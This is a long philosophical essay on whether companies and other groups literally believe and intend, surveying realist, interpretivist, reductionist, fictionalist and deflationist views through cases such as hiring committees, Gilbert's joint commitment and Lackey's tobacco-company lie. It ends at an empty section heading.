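# Do companies literally believe and intend? Realism, interpretivism and fictionalism about group agents, and what carries over to language models

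## What is in dispute when a company is said to believe something

People say that organisations believe and intend things, just as they say it of one another, without finding it odd. Tollefsen (2015), in *Groups as Agents*, gives some everyday examples: Google intends to develop an automated car, and the US government believes that Syria has used chemical weapons. Economists also often model a firm as a single actor with beliefs and preferences, and scholars of international relations built models of the Cold War in which whole states were the players.

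Philosophers disagree about what makes it true that a company believes something, and some doubt that it is ever true. Some hold that a company can literally have beliefs of its own. Others hold that only individual people believe anything, and that talk of a company's beliefs is shorthand or a convenient pretence. There is now a similar disagreement about language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which people also describe as believing and wanting things.

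### Attitudes, and how they explain an action

Believing, wanting and intending are propositional attitudes, or attitudes for short. An attitude is a mental state directed at a proposition, which is something that can be true or false. The entry on belief in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual pattern as "S A that P", where S is whoever has the attitude, A is the kind of attitude and P is the proposition. If one investor hopes that interest rates will rise and another fears that they will, the two have different attitudes to the same proposition.

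A belief is true or false, while a desire is satisfied or unsatisfied. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* compares beliefs to assertions and desires to commands. An intention is more than a desire, because someone who intends to do something has settled on doing it and makes other plans around it.

A belief and a desire together explain an action. Suppose a shopkeeper cancels her winter order of coats because she believes that sales will fall and wants to avoid being left with unsold stock. Neither the belief nor the desire alone explains the cancellation. If she had the same belief but wanted to ruin a rival by selling large numbers of cheap coats, she might have ordered more. The explanation also supports a prediction that if someone persuaded her that sales would rise, she would probably reinstate the order.

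The explanation reads just as well if a retail chain with thousands of employees takes her place. The chain did cancel an order, but perhaps a forecasting team produced the sales estimate, the finance department set the limit on unsold stock, and a buyer who had never seen the estimate followed the purchasing rules. No single person may have had both the belief and the desire that explain the cancellation, which raises the question of what, if anything, did.

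### Crowds, joint actions and organisations

The word "group" covers very different things. In *Pluralistic summativism about group belief*, Fernando Broncano-Berrocal collects sentences from the internet that ascribe beliefs to BP's board, a jury, a mob and the market, which was "finally starting to believe" that Elon Musk would buy Twitter. A single account of group belief may not fit all of these.

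Mere collections, such as everyone born in the 1990s, are at one end of the range. The philosopher Christian List, in *Three kinds of collective attitudes* (2014), calls a generation a statistical collective, since its members need have nothing in common except when they were born. A pollster can still report what the generation thinks, but the report is a summary that depends on the rule used to summarise. British voters chose to leave the European Union by 52% to 48%. Broncano-Berrocal notes that people could reasonably disagree about whether that makes it true that "Brits believe the UK should leave".

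Talk of what "the market" expects can work in much the same way. List's example is the Iowa Presidential Election Market, where in 2012 traders bought and sold a bet that paid one dollar if Barack Obama won and nothing if he lost. A trader who thought an Obama victory 60% likely, and who cared only about the average payoff, would pay up to 60 cents for the bet. Observers could read a price of 60 cents as the market's degree of belief that Obama would win, without supposing that the traders together formed something with a mind.

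People who act together have more in common than that. Two neighbours carrying a piano downstairs must each intend to do it with the other and rely on the other to intend the same. Still, List, in *What is it like to be a group agent?* (2015), holds that the individuals' intentions are enough to account for such a joint action, without a further intention belonging to the pair. Philip Pettit, in *Five elements of group agency* (2023), likewise holds that performing a joint action does not make people into a group agent, so carrying the piano does not make the neighbours a group that might have beliefs of its own.

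An organisation is something more than its current members. Every justice who sat on the US Supreme Court in 1900 is dead, but the court continues, with its procedures and precedents. *Five elements of group agency* sets out conditions for this sort of group, which include acting flexibly as its goals require, having members who go along with the guidance of an authorised spokesperson or a constructed voice, and being able to make and honour commitments.

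From here on, "group agent" means a group organised so that the group as a whole appears to form beliefs and goals and to act on them. This definition leaves open whether the group really has beliefs and goals. For List, a group agent really does have them, and his examples include companies, collegial courts, universities and states. A stampede does not qualify, because individual panic explains it better than any common purpose. He argues that we presume a human being is an agent because of what we know about humans in general, but that anyone who says a particular group is an agent has to argue for it.

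The dispute is substantive for group agents because what they seem to believe can differ from what their members believe. In List's example, a state may act on something its intelligence services have established but most citizens have never considered. A poll of the citizens would therefore not reveal what the state seems to believe.

### One sentence, five readings

A web page about open source software, whose code anyone may read, use and change, once included the sentence "Google believes that open source is good for everyone." In a later version, Google "believes open source solves real-world problems for everyone." The company also reports that it has released millions of lines of code under open source licences. The short form, "Google believes that open source is good", has at least five possible readings.

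Realism is the view that some groups literally have attitudes of their own, and that talk of these attitudes is not just a way of describing what their members think. Its best-known defenders, List and Pettit, argue largely from results about voting. They rely on functionalism, the view that a state is a belief or desire because of what it does inside a system, whatever the system is made of. Google's belief that open source is good would then be whatever arrangement of people, committees and rules represents open source as good and steers the company accordingly.

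Interpretivism holds that to have attitudes is to be reliably understandable and predictable as a rational agent, so an interpretivist would start from the company's conduct. Google publishes code and builds products on code that others have published. If crediting Google with the belief, along with some plausible goals, makes sense of this record and lets an outsider anticipate what it will do next, then for the interpretivist Google has the belief. There is no further question about which committee or document contains it.

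Eliminative reductionists treat the sentence as shorthand for facts about individuals, so it requires no group mind. The simplest way to spell this out is the summative account, on which a group believes something when all or most of its members do. That looks wrong for Google, where many employees may have no view about software licences. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig therefore offers a more elaborate restatement, in which certain people have the standing to act or speak for others. He writes that when we look into how a corporation acts, "we find behind the veil only individual agents".

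Fictionalists think it is useful to say that a company believes something, but they deny that this is literally true and hold that speakers need not mean it literally. A reader of the Sherlock Holmes stories can work out where Holmes would go next without supposing that he ever lived. Similarly, an investor can infer Google's next release of code from its "belief" without supposing that Google literally has one. Some lawyers and economists speak of companies in roughly this way.

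Deflationists think the question doesn't deserve this much work. They hold that a group has attitudes simply because it meets the ordinary criteria for using the words, and that there is no deeper fact to discover. Google has officially stated its position and more or less acts in line with it. Competent English speakers need nothing more to say that the company believes it, so on this view it does. The questions worth asking are practical ones, such as what we use this kind of talk for.

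The five positions differ on whether any sentence of this kind can be literally true, and on what would make it true. A realist or an interpretivist could still reject this particular sentence. If the web page was pure marketing and Google was quietly planning to close its code, they could say that it does not believe that open source is good but does believe many other things.

| Position | Is the sentence literally true? | Can it be restated in terms of individuals? | Must a good explanation use it? |
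|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Yes | No | Yes, for some of what the company does |
| Interpretivism | Yes, if the company is reliably understandable in this way | The view leaves this open | It must help people understand and predict the company; whether they could manage without it is open |
| Eliminative reductionism | Only as shorthand | Yes | No |
| Fictionalism | No | Perhaps; nothing hangs on it | Perhaps; a fiction can be hard to do without |
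| Deflationism | Yes, in the ordinary sense | Perhaps; nothing hangs on it | No; it can be true and explain little |

An answer in one of the three columns does not always determine the answers in the others. A fictionalist may accept that economists could never replace talk of firms with talk of individuals, but still deny that firms believe anything. A deflationist can say that Google has beliefs while doubting that those beliefs explain much.

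Realism and interpretivism also answer different questions, though the table lists them as rivals. Realists say that some groups have attitudes, while interpretivists say what it is to have an attitude, for people as much as for companies. Tollefsen holds both views, arguing from an interpretivist account of belief that certain organisations really are believers. List and Pettit reach a similar conclusion from functionalism. Someone could also be an interpretivist about people and a sceptic about companies, on the grounds that companies behave too erratically for anyone to interpret reliably.

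### Literal, irreducible and conscious

Much of the argument about group minds conflates the claims that a group literally has beliefs, that those beliefs are irreducible, and that the group is conscious.

A chemist can restate "There is water in the glass" in terms of molecules, and the original sentence is still literally true. Similarly, "Google believes that open source is good" might be literally true even if someone could restate it entirely in terms of people and their dealings with one another. Johannes Himmelreich argues in *Existence, Really?* (2021) that, on at least one respectable view of what it is for something to exist, group minds could exist even if claims about them could be paraphrased as claims about individuals.

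Himmelreich also suspects that the two main camps mean different things by "exist". List and Pettit stress that talk of group agents does not translate readily into talk of individuals and that it gives us a distinct way of understanding the social world. This fits the view that a thing exists if our best theories have to mention it. Ludwig asks what it takes to make statements about corporations true, which fits a stricter view, on which only the most basic of the things that make statements true really exist. If individuals make every truth about companies true, but the best economic theories still have to mention companies, then companies exist on the first view and not on the second. The two camps could therefore agree on every fact about how companies work and still disagree about whether companies exist. I doubt that this is the whole dispute, and Himmelreich does not say that it is,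 but it probably accounts for some of it.

Realists call a company's beliefs "irreducible", but they still think those beliefs depend on its staff. In List's version, what the group believes cannot differ unless its members' attitudes or contributions also differ. He denies only that the group's view on a question must be a function of the members' views on that same question.

Whether a company is conscious is a separate question from whether it has beliefs. List distinguishes awareness from experience. An organisation is aware of a piece of information if it can call the information up, report it and act on it, so the FBI can plainly be aware, in this sense, of a fact in an investigation. Experience is what it feels like to see red or be in pain. List tentatively argues that group agents have no experiences, relying on a theory of consciousness that he admits is controversial. He remains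 a realist about their beliefs because his definition of an agent does not mention experience. Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious, but a realist about group belief need not agree. Some critics hold that nothing can believe anything unless it has experiences. They need to argue for that requirement, because showing that companies have no experiences does not establish it.

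### What could settle it

Seven kinds of evidence bear on the dispute, but not all on the same part of it. Imagined cases, such as a committee that votes for something none of its members privately believes, can refute a proposed definition of group belief. But these cases rest on intuitions, and Broncano-Berrocal shows that cases with the same structure can prompt opposite intuitions. The way people talk is evidence of what they mean when they say a company believes something, but they can mean it literally and be wrong. Mathematical results about voting are firmer evidence. They can rule out some simple ways of reducing a group's judgments to its members' judgments, but they do not show that the group has a mind.

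Interpretivists hold that to have beliefs is to be reliably predictable as a rational agent. Everyone else treats this predictability only as evidence of belief, since false theories sometimes explain things well too, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* points out. A harder test is whether explaining a company's behaviour through individuals alone leaves anything out. This test matters most to realists, who say that it does.

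Experiments can show when ordinary people ascribe attitudes to groups and machines. The results matter most to deflationists, because they recognise only the ordinary criteria for ascribing attitudes. Legal practice adds cases in which money depends on the answer. Courts hold tobacco companies responsible, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this as a reason to think that companies literally have intentions, since the responsibility is literal too. But the law also openly uses fictions, so a court's finding that a company intended something may not settle whether it did.

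## Imagined cases: is a group's belief made out of its members' beliefs?

Philosophers test their definitions of group belief mainly on small invented groups, such as hiring committees and people out for a walk. The best-known definitions all start from facts about individuals, but differ on whether those facts must include the members' own beliefs.

### Adding up the members

Anthony Quinton gave the classic statement of the summative account in 1975. In his example, "The French middle class is thrifty" means that all or most of its members are thrifty, or at least the most influential ones. "The British aristocracy is hierarchically arranged" is different, because no single aristocrat is hierarchically arranged. As Broncano-Berrocal explains, Quinton thought that beliefs always work like thrift, so ascribing a belief to a group is an indirect way of ascribing it to its members. This seems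 right for the passengers on a train, who as a group believe that it is going to London because each of them does.

The view that a group's belief is made out of its members' beliefs seems less right for a hiring committee. Suppose half the members think Brook is the best candidate and Chen the worst, the other half think the reverse, and everyone ranks Adams second. They settle on Adams, and the chair tells the dean that in the committee's view Adams is the best candidate, though no member thinks so. If the committee does believe this, a group can believe something that none of its members believes. Stoutland (2008), in *The Ontology of Social Agency*, describes a company that aims at a sales figure none of its managers aims at, a compromise between their different aims.

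The counterexample depends on what exactly the committee is said to believe. By the end of the meeting, every member may well believe that the committee should offer Adams the job, since no one else can get enough support. The summative account can attribute that belief to the committee because all the members hold it. The counterexample works only if the committee believes the stronger claim that Adams is the best candidate, and a defender of Quinton can reply that the committee said this without believing it.

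Margaret Gilbert, who has done most to develop an alternative, also argues against the account from the other direction. She imagines a university whose Food Committee believes that the faculty drink too much coffee. The Library Committee has exactly the same members but no opinion about coffee, because it deals only with the library. If a group believed exactly what most of its members believed, two groups with the same members could not differ in this way.

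One repair is to require common knowledge, meaning that most members believe the claim, everyone knows that they do, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. A philosophy department then doesn't count as believing that eating meat is immoral if its members all secretly think so but are afraid to say so. The requirement does not help with the two committees, because they have the same members, who know the same things about one another. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey rejects Gilbert's intuition. She thinks a committee's remit does not limit what it can believe, so the Library Committee does have a belief about coffee.

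### Committing to a view together

Gilbert's own account does not require any member to hold the belief. It relies on joint commitment, her term for a commitment that people make together and that none can cancel alone. Townsend (2015), in *Joint Commitment and Collective Belief*, discusses Gilbert's example of Roz and Mark. Roz thinks that no country is ever justified in taking up arms against another. Mark forcefully asserts that a defensive war can be justified, and Roz, who would rather not argue, says "Yes, indeed". According to Gilbert, the two now collectively believe that a defensive war can be justified, even if Mark was also saying the opposite of what he thinks.

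To form the belief, each person openly expresses readiness to let the claim stand as their joint view, though silence is often enough. Once it is common knowledge between them that everyone has done this, they are jointly committed to believing the claim "as a body", which means they must speak and act, as far as they can, like a single believer. Roz may still say that she personally disagrees, but if she contradicts the joint view without making clear that she is speaking for herself, Mark has the standing to rebuke her. Changing her mind doesn't release her from the commitment, because only the two of them together can end it.

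Gilbert treats members' standing to rebuke one another as important evidence. If a committee member contradicts the committee's report while presenting it, the other members feel entitled to complain, and the members' private beliefs would not explain why. Her account also fits her judgments about the earlier cases. The hiring committee has committed itself to the view that Adams is best, while the people on the Library Committee have committed themselves to a view about coffee only as the Food Committee.

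In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tollefsen objects that Gilbert's account is circular, because to do their part, members must already understand what it is for a group to believe something as a body, which is what the account was meant to explain. Gilbert replies that a "plural subject", her name for people bound by a joint commitment, is a technical notion that she defines without assuming any idea of group belief. Tollefsen then doubts that ordinary committee members have this notion, even implicitly.

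A company's size is another difficulty. The philosopher Raimo Tuomela points out that an assembly-line worker at IBM has never expressed readiness to believe anything about IBM's profits. Gilbert suggests that the board might be jointly committed to a belief that, by convention, counts as the company's.

Tuomela makes this division of authority part of his definition of group belief. He distinguishes a group's operative members, whom its rules authorise to settle its views, from everyone else. A group believes something when its operative members, acting in their official positions, jointly accept it as the group's view, and the other members tend to go along with it or at least ought to. The operative members and the others must also mutually believe that these conditions hold. Accepting a claim means adopting it as a basis for action or reasoning, which a person can do at will and without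 believing it. A director who personally thinks it wrong to dismiss 10,000 employees can still accept, as a director, that the company should dismiss them.

This suits large organisations better, but Tollefsen finds the same circularity in it, because the directors have to accept the claim "as the view of the group". Tuomela answers that he is stating when such ascriptions are true, not analysing the concept. Tollefsen's further worry seems to me more serious. Suppose General Motors and the Federal Reserve both believe that interest rates should fall, but their members meet quite different conditions. We can learn from a list of the conditions how each came to have the belief, but not what makes it the same belief in both, or a belief at all.

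### Two people washing the dishes

Suppose two flatmates, Ann and Ben, intend to wash the dishes together. Their shared intention requires more than each intending to wash the dishes, since each might plan to do it alone.

John Searle answers that each flatmate has a we-intention, an intention held by an individual with the form "we will do this". He compares people in a park who all run for shelter when it rains with actors who make the same movements as part of a play. Only the actors intend something together. Searle thinks the capacity for we-intentions is biologically basic and that each we-intention is entirely within one person's brain, so Ann could have hers even if Ben were a hallucination. Critics reply that if the two we-intentions need no connection with each other, it is luck that one flatmate washes while the other dries.

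Michael Bratman explains shared intention in terms of ordinary individual intentions. Ann and Ben each intend that they wash the dishes. Each also intends that they do it because of both intentions and through plans that fit together, and all this is common knowledge between them. Their plans can fit together without being identical, as when Ann wants a particular detergent and Ben cares only that the water is hot. But if they want different detergents and neither will compromise, they have no shared intention.

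Stoutland and others object that people can intend only their own actions, and Ann cannot decide what Ben does. Bratman replies that someone can intend *that* a thing happen, as a parent intends that her children go to college. The critics answer that the parent really intends to do something herself that will help bring this about, whereas washing the dishes together depends equally on Ben.

Gilbert holds that Ann and Ben are jointly committed to washing the dishes as a body, so if Ben leaves halfway through, Ann is entitled to complain even if he never promised to stay. Bratman agrees that people who act together often owe each other something, but he thinks the obligation comes from separate moral principles, such as those about keeping faith with people. He also thinks some shared intentions involve no obligation.

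Of these three philosophers, only Gilbert attributes an intention to the pair itself. For Searle, Ann and Ben each have a we-intention in their own mind. For Bratman, their shared intention is a pattern formed by their individual intentions, and it belongs to no third subject. Gilbert thinks that the joint commitment makes Ann and Ben a plural subject, and that this subject intends to wash the dishes. She requires much less of a group than List and Pettit, who deny that acting together is enough to make people a group agent. A realist about companies could consistently accept Bratman's account of the dishwashing case.

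### The tobacco company's board

Lackey's main objection to Gilbert is that Gilbert's account treats some group lies as sincere statements. *Group belief*, an article for Oxford University Press, gives a slightly fictionalised case about the tobacco company Philip Morris. All the directors believe the evidence that smoking is addictive and linked to lung cancer. Because of the money at stake, they openly agree on a company position that smoking is neither highly addictive nor bad for one's health, and the company says so in its advertising. The directors have jointly accepted this position, so on Gilbert's account the company believes it and the advertisements are sincere. A company could then believe at will what its whole board knows to be false, and it would never need to lie.

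Lackey calls the objection decisive, but Gilbert could reply that, on her account, a joint commitment to believe something includes conducting the group's joint business on the assumption that it is true. A board that advertised cigarettes as safe while setting money aside for lawsuits from cancer patients would be committed to *saying* that smoking is safe, but would not be acting as a body that believed it. In Lackey's version, however, the company also acts and plans on its official position. Such a company would be strange, but it would still seem to be lying.

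Lackey's own account again bases a group's belief on its members' beliefs. A significant percentage of the operative members must believe the claim, and their grounds for believing it, taken together, must not be substantively incoherent. On this account, Philip Morris believes that smoking is dangerous, and its advertisements are lies. The hiring committee does not believe that Adams is the best candidate.

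The coherence condition is meant for cases such as an English department that agrees Sarah Peters is the best candidate. Half the members think she is highly qualified, while the other half think she is highly unqualified and want to sabotage the department. Lackey denies that the department believes anything here, because the members' reasons conflict so badly that there is nothing to assess as rational and no basis for further decisions.

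This condition probably excludes too much. Nagel, in *New Frontiers in Epistemic Evaluation*, suggests that an anti-vaccination group might believe that a vaccine does not prevent serious illness even if its members have conflicting reasons for thinking so. Pettigrew (2021), in *Believing is said of groups in many ways*, describes scientists who all favour one theory over its rival. Half think it is simpler but explains less, and care most about simplicity, while the other half think the reverse and care most about explanation. If this community funds research that makes sense only if the theory is true, and teaches from textbooks that favour it, the natural explanation is that the community believes the theory.

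Lackey also objects that Gilbert's account makes a group's belief depend on how much time the group had to decide. Suppose a group is split over which of two horses will win and, with the race about to start, agrees to name a third horse that is everyone's second choice. With more time, the majority would have persuaded the minority to accept its favourite. Pettigrew replies that individuals also reach different beliefs when they are hurried, so it is hard to see why groups shouldn't.

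Lackey's account also has a loophole. Hyska (2023), in *On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself*, imagines a drug company where nearly all the directors know from confidential tests that a pill is unsafe when its coating is crushed. A spokesperson who has not seen the tests guesses at a press conference that the crushed pill is safe. The company has asserted something it does not believe, but Lackey holds that a lie also requires an intention to deceive, and the directors did not even know the statement was being made. An executive could keep spokespeople uninformed so that the company's false statements would not count as lies. Hyska argues that to call the spokesperson's statement a company lie, Lackey would have to let a company intend something that few or none of its members know about. That would bring her closer to the realists, at least about intention.

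### More than one kind of group belief

Broncano-Berrocal thinks much of this disagreement comes from looking for a single definition. Under his pluralistic summativism, there are three main kinds of group belief. A dominant belief is held by a significant percentage of all members, an operative belief by a significant percentage of the operative members, and an authorised belief by enough members whose opinions carry enough weight to fix the group's position.

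Even a small group's position can differ from what most of its members believe. Suppose two experts and eight other people decide a question under a rule that counts each expert's opinion as five points and everyone else's as one. If the experts say yes and the others say no, the group's position is yes, by ten points to eight.

In one of his examples about Facebook, most directors and major shareholders think remote work is less efficient, but Mark Zuckerberg, whose opinion decides the matter, thinks it is more efficient. Two people arguing about what "Facebook believes" may have different kinds of belief in mind, and both may be right. If the police believe something racist, blame can also depend on whether most officers, the senior ranks or the chief hold the belief.

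All three kinds require at least some members to hold the belief, so Broncano-Berrocal would say the hiring committee has only accepted that Adams is best. He considers a broader pluralism, on which organised groups can also have beliefs no member holds, but doubts the two sorts of state would have enough in common for both to count as belief.

Pettigrew is a less restrictive pluralist. He agrees with Lackey that at least one notion of group belief must make sense of corporate lies, but he is not convinced that every notion must. This weakens her objection considerably, because Gilbert's account might still describe something worth calling group belief even if it is the wrong one for deciding whether a tobacco company lied. Broncano-Berrocal cites a version of Pettigrew's paper with a longer title, which adds "and so it should be said of them in none".

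### Belief or only acceptance

Other philosophers, whom Gilbert calls rejectionists, think that what she and Tuomela describe is real but is not belief. They hold that groups accept claims, in the sense explained above, and that only individuals believe them.

They give several reasons. L. Jonathan Cohen held that to believe something is to be disposed to feel that it is true. Gilbert and Pilchman (2014) write in *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups* that, on this view, the ability to believe is inextricably linked to feelings, which a company presumably lacks. K. Brad Wray and Anthonie Meijers stress that groups adopt positions to serve practical goals. In one of Lackey's examples, a philosophy department declares Jane Smith the most qualified applicant because the administration is likely to approve her. That is a sensible reason to adopt a position, but it has no bearing on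 whether she is the most qualified. Raul Hakli argues from voluntary control, since a committee can reverse its view by a vote, but a person cannot simply decide to believe that it is raining.

In a series of replies beginning with *Belief and acceptance as features of groups* (2002), Gilbert thinks that the arguments about goals and control confuse the group with its members. In one of her examples, three allied states believe that bombing a country will achieve their goal. Each now wants the bombing to stop for its own reasons, but when their delegates meet, they discuss whether it is working and agree that against this enemy it is as likely to have the opposite effect. The alliance changed its view because of the evidence, even though the delegates had private motives. Gilbert says similarly about control that even if Roz and Mark each chose to speak, it does not follow that the pair chose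 its belief.

This reply works well for the alliance but badly for the tobacco company. The company's directors discussed the money openly and adopted the position because of it, so the board itself had the commercial motive.

Tollefsen answers the argument from control differently. She argues that people's inability to believe at will is an empirical fact about people, and that other kinds of believer might be able to do it. Gilbert adds that it begs the question to take a list of features from human belief and require groups to have them all. In her view, an account of belief should cover whatever people call belief without hesitation, unless there is a good reason to leave something out. Rejectionists reply that they have a good reason, since many philosophers distinguish acceptance from belief by saying that acceptance is voluntary and serves practical goals. Gilbert and Pilchman concede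 that the debate has reached "something of a stalemate". Critics of interpretivism use the same distinction, because a company that merely accepts a claim may behave just like one that believes it.

Townsend tries to resolve the stalemate by changing what the members commit themselves to. Someone might decide that believing her work is going well would be good for her, and resolve to believe it, without yet believing it. To believe it, she has to settle whether her work *is* going well. Townsend therefore proposes that a group believes a claim when its members are jointly committed to it as true. The alliance passes this test, but Roz and Mark probably fail it, and so does a tobacco board that has asked only whether the belief would be good for business.

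This improves on Gilbert's account but does not fully answer Lackey. For the advertisements to be lies, the company must believe that smoking is harmful, not just lack the belief that it is safe. On Townsend's account, the company can believe this only if the directors have settled the question together. If each director read the evidence alone and nobody ever raised the question, the company would have no belief about the matter.

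### How much the cases can settle

The opposite intuitions that Broncano-Berrocal describes come from pairs of cases. In one case, an anthropologist reports that the Zuni tribe believes that the north is the region of force and destruction. The report looks doubtful once we learn that every member privately thinks so but keeps quiet for fear of mockery. In the matching case, the members of a board all find the chief executive obnoxious, but they hide it to protect their chances of promotion, and each assumes that they are alone. A shareholder reads their answers to a questionnaire and concludes that the board thinks the chief executive is obnoxious, and this conclusion sounds fine. In both groups, everyone has the belief and nobody knows that the others do.

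Other pairs of cases work the same way. It seems to many people that the philosophy department believes Jane Smith is the most qualified. But if a menacing guard asks a dress code committee whether the naked king's clothes are appropriate, and the members all nod, hardly anyone would say the committee believes they are. Broncano-Berrocal contrasts Lackey's English department with three students who measure the angles of an equilateral triangle. One finds that each angle is 60 degrees, another 61, and the third, using a faulty protractor, 62. Their grounds conflict, but all three conclude that the triangle is equilateral, and it seems natural to say that the group believes this.

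He then checks the rival theories against eight such cases. By his count, the standard summative accounts fit four of them, and accounts like Gilbert's also fit four. He prefers the summative accounts because they also fit widely accepted criteria for belief, such as being involuntary and responding to evidence. But Gilbert does not accept that group beliefs must meet all of these criteria, so her opponents cannot use them to break the tie without first answering her.

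The train example does show that joint commitment cannot define belief for every group, since the passengers have made no such commitment about where the train is going. Gilbert now says that her conditions are sufficient for group belief but not necessary. The hiring committee example also shows that "what the committee thinks" is ambiguous, since it can mean what the members think or the position the committee has adopted. The example doesn't settle whether adopting a position is a way of believing something, because two people could agree on every detail of the meeting, including how each member ranked the candidates and what the chair told the dean, and still disagree about that.

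## Evidence from language: metaphor, shorthand or literal report

Sentences about what a committee or other group thinks can be ambiguous. Some are about individuals, others are figures of speech, and it is disputed whether any literally ascribe an attitude to the group.

### Four readings

"The people in the park wanted to stay dry, so they ran under the gazebo" is a claim about each person there. Roelofs, in *Joint Mental States and Quasi-Agential Groups*, calls this the distributive reading, on which the sentence is equivalent to a series of sentences, one for each person. It is literally true, but it attributes wants only to individuals.

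"The White House said that the president would sign the bill" uses metonymy, in which the name of one thing stands for something connected with it, here a building for people who work there. Metonymy changes who the sentence is about but not what the verb means. "The White House believes the bill will pass" may therefore be about one press secretary, a few aides, or the administration as an organisation. If it is about the administration, we still have to ask whether a group can literally believe something.

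"The bond market judged the budget harshly" is a metaphor. Investors sold government bonds, prices fell, and a journalist described this as if someone had passed judgment.

Finally, a sentence may literally ascribe attitudes to an organisation. In Roelofs's example, a court believed that the defendant had committed the act, wanted to punish such acts harshly, and so decided on a harsh punishment. Roelofs thinks this can be a good explanation even if most of the judges lack some of these attitudes. List and Pettit also take much everyday talk about groups literally. Spiegel (2026), who criticises them for this, notes that they do not read sentences about Russia or Facebook as mere metaphors. Quinton thought such talk was metaphorical. Fictionalists such as Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, can accept that the sentences have their literal meaning but deny that they are literally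 true.

Simple grammatical tests do not separate these readings well. "The company believes that the strike will end, and so does its chief executive" sounds natural, which suggests that "believes" means the same thing in both halves. If it had two meanings, the sentence should sound like a joke, as "She left in a rage and a taxi" does. But "The bond market was nervous, and so was the finance minister" also sounds natural, even though the market is probably not literally nervous.

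Denying a sentence can help show whether people take it literally. If a journalist writes that the bond market judged a policy and someone objects that the market didn't really judge anything, the journalist can agree and explain that many people sold bonds. But if someone objects that a company doesn't really intend to close a plant, most listeners would take this as news about the plant. This suggests that people don't hear the sentence about the company as a figure of speech, though experiments are a better guide than one writer's intuition.

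### Markets, electorates and companies

Pettit argues in *Five elements of group agency* that talk of what a market or an electorate thinks is figurative, but talk of what a company thinks need not be, because a company makes contracts, speaks for itself and can be held to what it says. If the bond market "expects" interest rates to fall and the next day traders start betting that they will rise, nobody has broken their word. But if a company tells its workers that the plant will stay open and then announces its closure, the workers can complain that the company misled them, and they may be able to sue it.

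Whether a claim about a group is literal depends on the verb as well as the kind of group. An electorate literally elects a president, through an official procedure in which voters take part. But a commentator who says the electorate "wanted a divided government" is probably speaking figuratively, since perhaps no voter wanted one, and nobody has the authority to speak for the electorate on the matter.

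Pettit's contrast shows that people have good reason to treat companies differently from markets, but it is weaker evidence that companies have beliefs. Someone who thinks that only individuals have attitudes can agree that companies make contracts, and explain this by rules that people have set up, under which an officer's signature binds the company's assets. Pettit needs the further claim that a company can keep its commitments only if something in it works as beliefs and intentions do, and that claim is about how companies are organised.

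### Would a metaphor make everyone wrong?

Tollefsen argues in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy against treating "The Federal Reserve believes that interest rates ought to remain low" as a useful metaphor. If such statements were strictly false, journalists, lawyers and social scientists would be continually spreading falsehoods. She finds this result odd and takes it as some evidence against the metaphorical reading.

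Tollefsen's argument is weak against the view that people mean these statements metaphorically. The journalist who wrote about the bond market misinformed nobody, because readers understood that investors had sold bonds. If "the Federal Reserve believes" works in the same way, readers learn something true about its officials or its policy. The argument is stronger against the view that speakers mean the words literally and are wrong.

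Neither sincerity nor usefulness shows that a statement about a company's beliefs is literally true. For centuries astronomers sincerely taught that the sun went round the earth, and they predicted eclipses fairly well. Navigators can still find their position by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the earth, though they know there is no such sphere. Judges choose their words carefully, but a judge who finds that a company knew about a defect has taken care over whether the evidence meets a legal test, and may never have considered whether companies have minds.

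Tollefsen also accepts that someone can reject the metaphor reading without believing in group minds, since the statements could be true because of what individuals think, but rejects this option too in *Collective intentionality and the social sciences* (2002). Ludwig has developed this option in the most detail. He agrees that sentences about what groups do are often true, so he doesn't have to claim that people are widely mistaken, but he denies that any agents except individual people are needed to make them true.

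### How Ludwig restates "we lifted the piano"

Ludwig (2007) argues in *Collective Intentional Behavior from the Standpoint of Semantics* that people can do things together that nobody can do alone, such as singing a duet or playing a game of chess, without anything other than the individuals doing them. Ludwig thinks that inferring a further agent rests on a mistake about the logical form of the sentences describing these actions, meaning the structure that determines what follows from them.

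In *Plural Action Sentences and Logical Form*, Ludwig (2017) begins with sentences about one person. On a standard analysis, "I lifted the piano" means that there was an event, it was a lifting of the piano, and I was its agent. Ludwig adds a sole agency requirement, which is that nobody else brought the event about in the relevant way. So someone who laid a single brick in the Great Wall of China cannot truly say "I built the Great Wall of China".

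"We lifted the piano" has two readings. Four competitors in a strongman contest might say it because each of them lifted the piano in turn, or four friends might say it because they lifted it together. With the details simplified, and with ∃e meaning "there is an event e such that", the two readings are:

- **In turn:** (each x of us)(∃e)(x and nobody else brought e about, and e was a lifting of the piano)
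- **Together:** (∃e)(each x of us)(x helped to bring e about, nobody outside the group did, and e was a lifting of the piano)

The two formulas differ mainly in the order of their opening phrases. The first describes a lifting for each person, and the second describes one lifting to which everyone contributed. In both, x stands for individual people, so the group never appears as an agent. Ludwig still accepts that groups exist, since "us" refers to one.

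On this analysis, people can do something together without intending to. Ludwig, in *The Ontology of Collective Action*, borrows an example from the philosopher Sara Chant in which an alarm goes off if two switches are flipped at once. Two people who don't know about each other or the alarm each flip a switch at the same time. "They set off the alarm" is literally true, but it gives us no reason to think the pair has a mind of its own.

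### Courts that change their members

Institutions look harder to treat in this way. In 1896 the US Supreme Court ruled that racial segregation was constitutional, and in 1954 it reversed itself. None of the 1954 justices had been on the court in 1896, so they were not reversing a ruling of their own. Stoutland thinks this kind of permanence helps to distinguish a senate or a company from people who merely nail up a board together, and that some attitudes belong to such a body and not to its members.

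Ludwig replies that "the Supreme Court" is a description, like "the president", and that membership is relative to a time. The justices serving in 1896 together brought about the 1896 ruling, and those serving in 1954 together brought about the 1954 ruling. The court could have had different members, but this is no more mysterious than the fact that someone else could have been president.

The reply seems to imply, oddly, that the court existed before it was created. Ludwig identifies the court with everyone who ever serves on it, and some of these people were alive before it was set up. He answers that the court did not yet exist *as a supreme court*, and that the same puzzle arises for a desk, whose parts are older than the desk. This consequence seems acceptable, though a realist can fairly say that ordinary speakers did not have this scattered collection of people in mind.

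### Spokespersons and the plant closure

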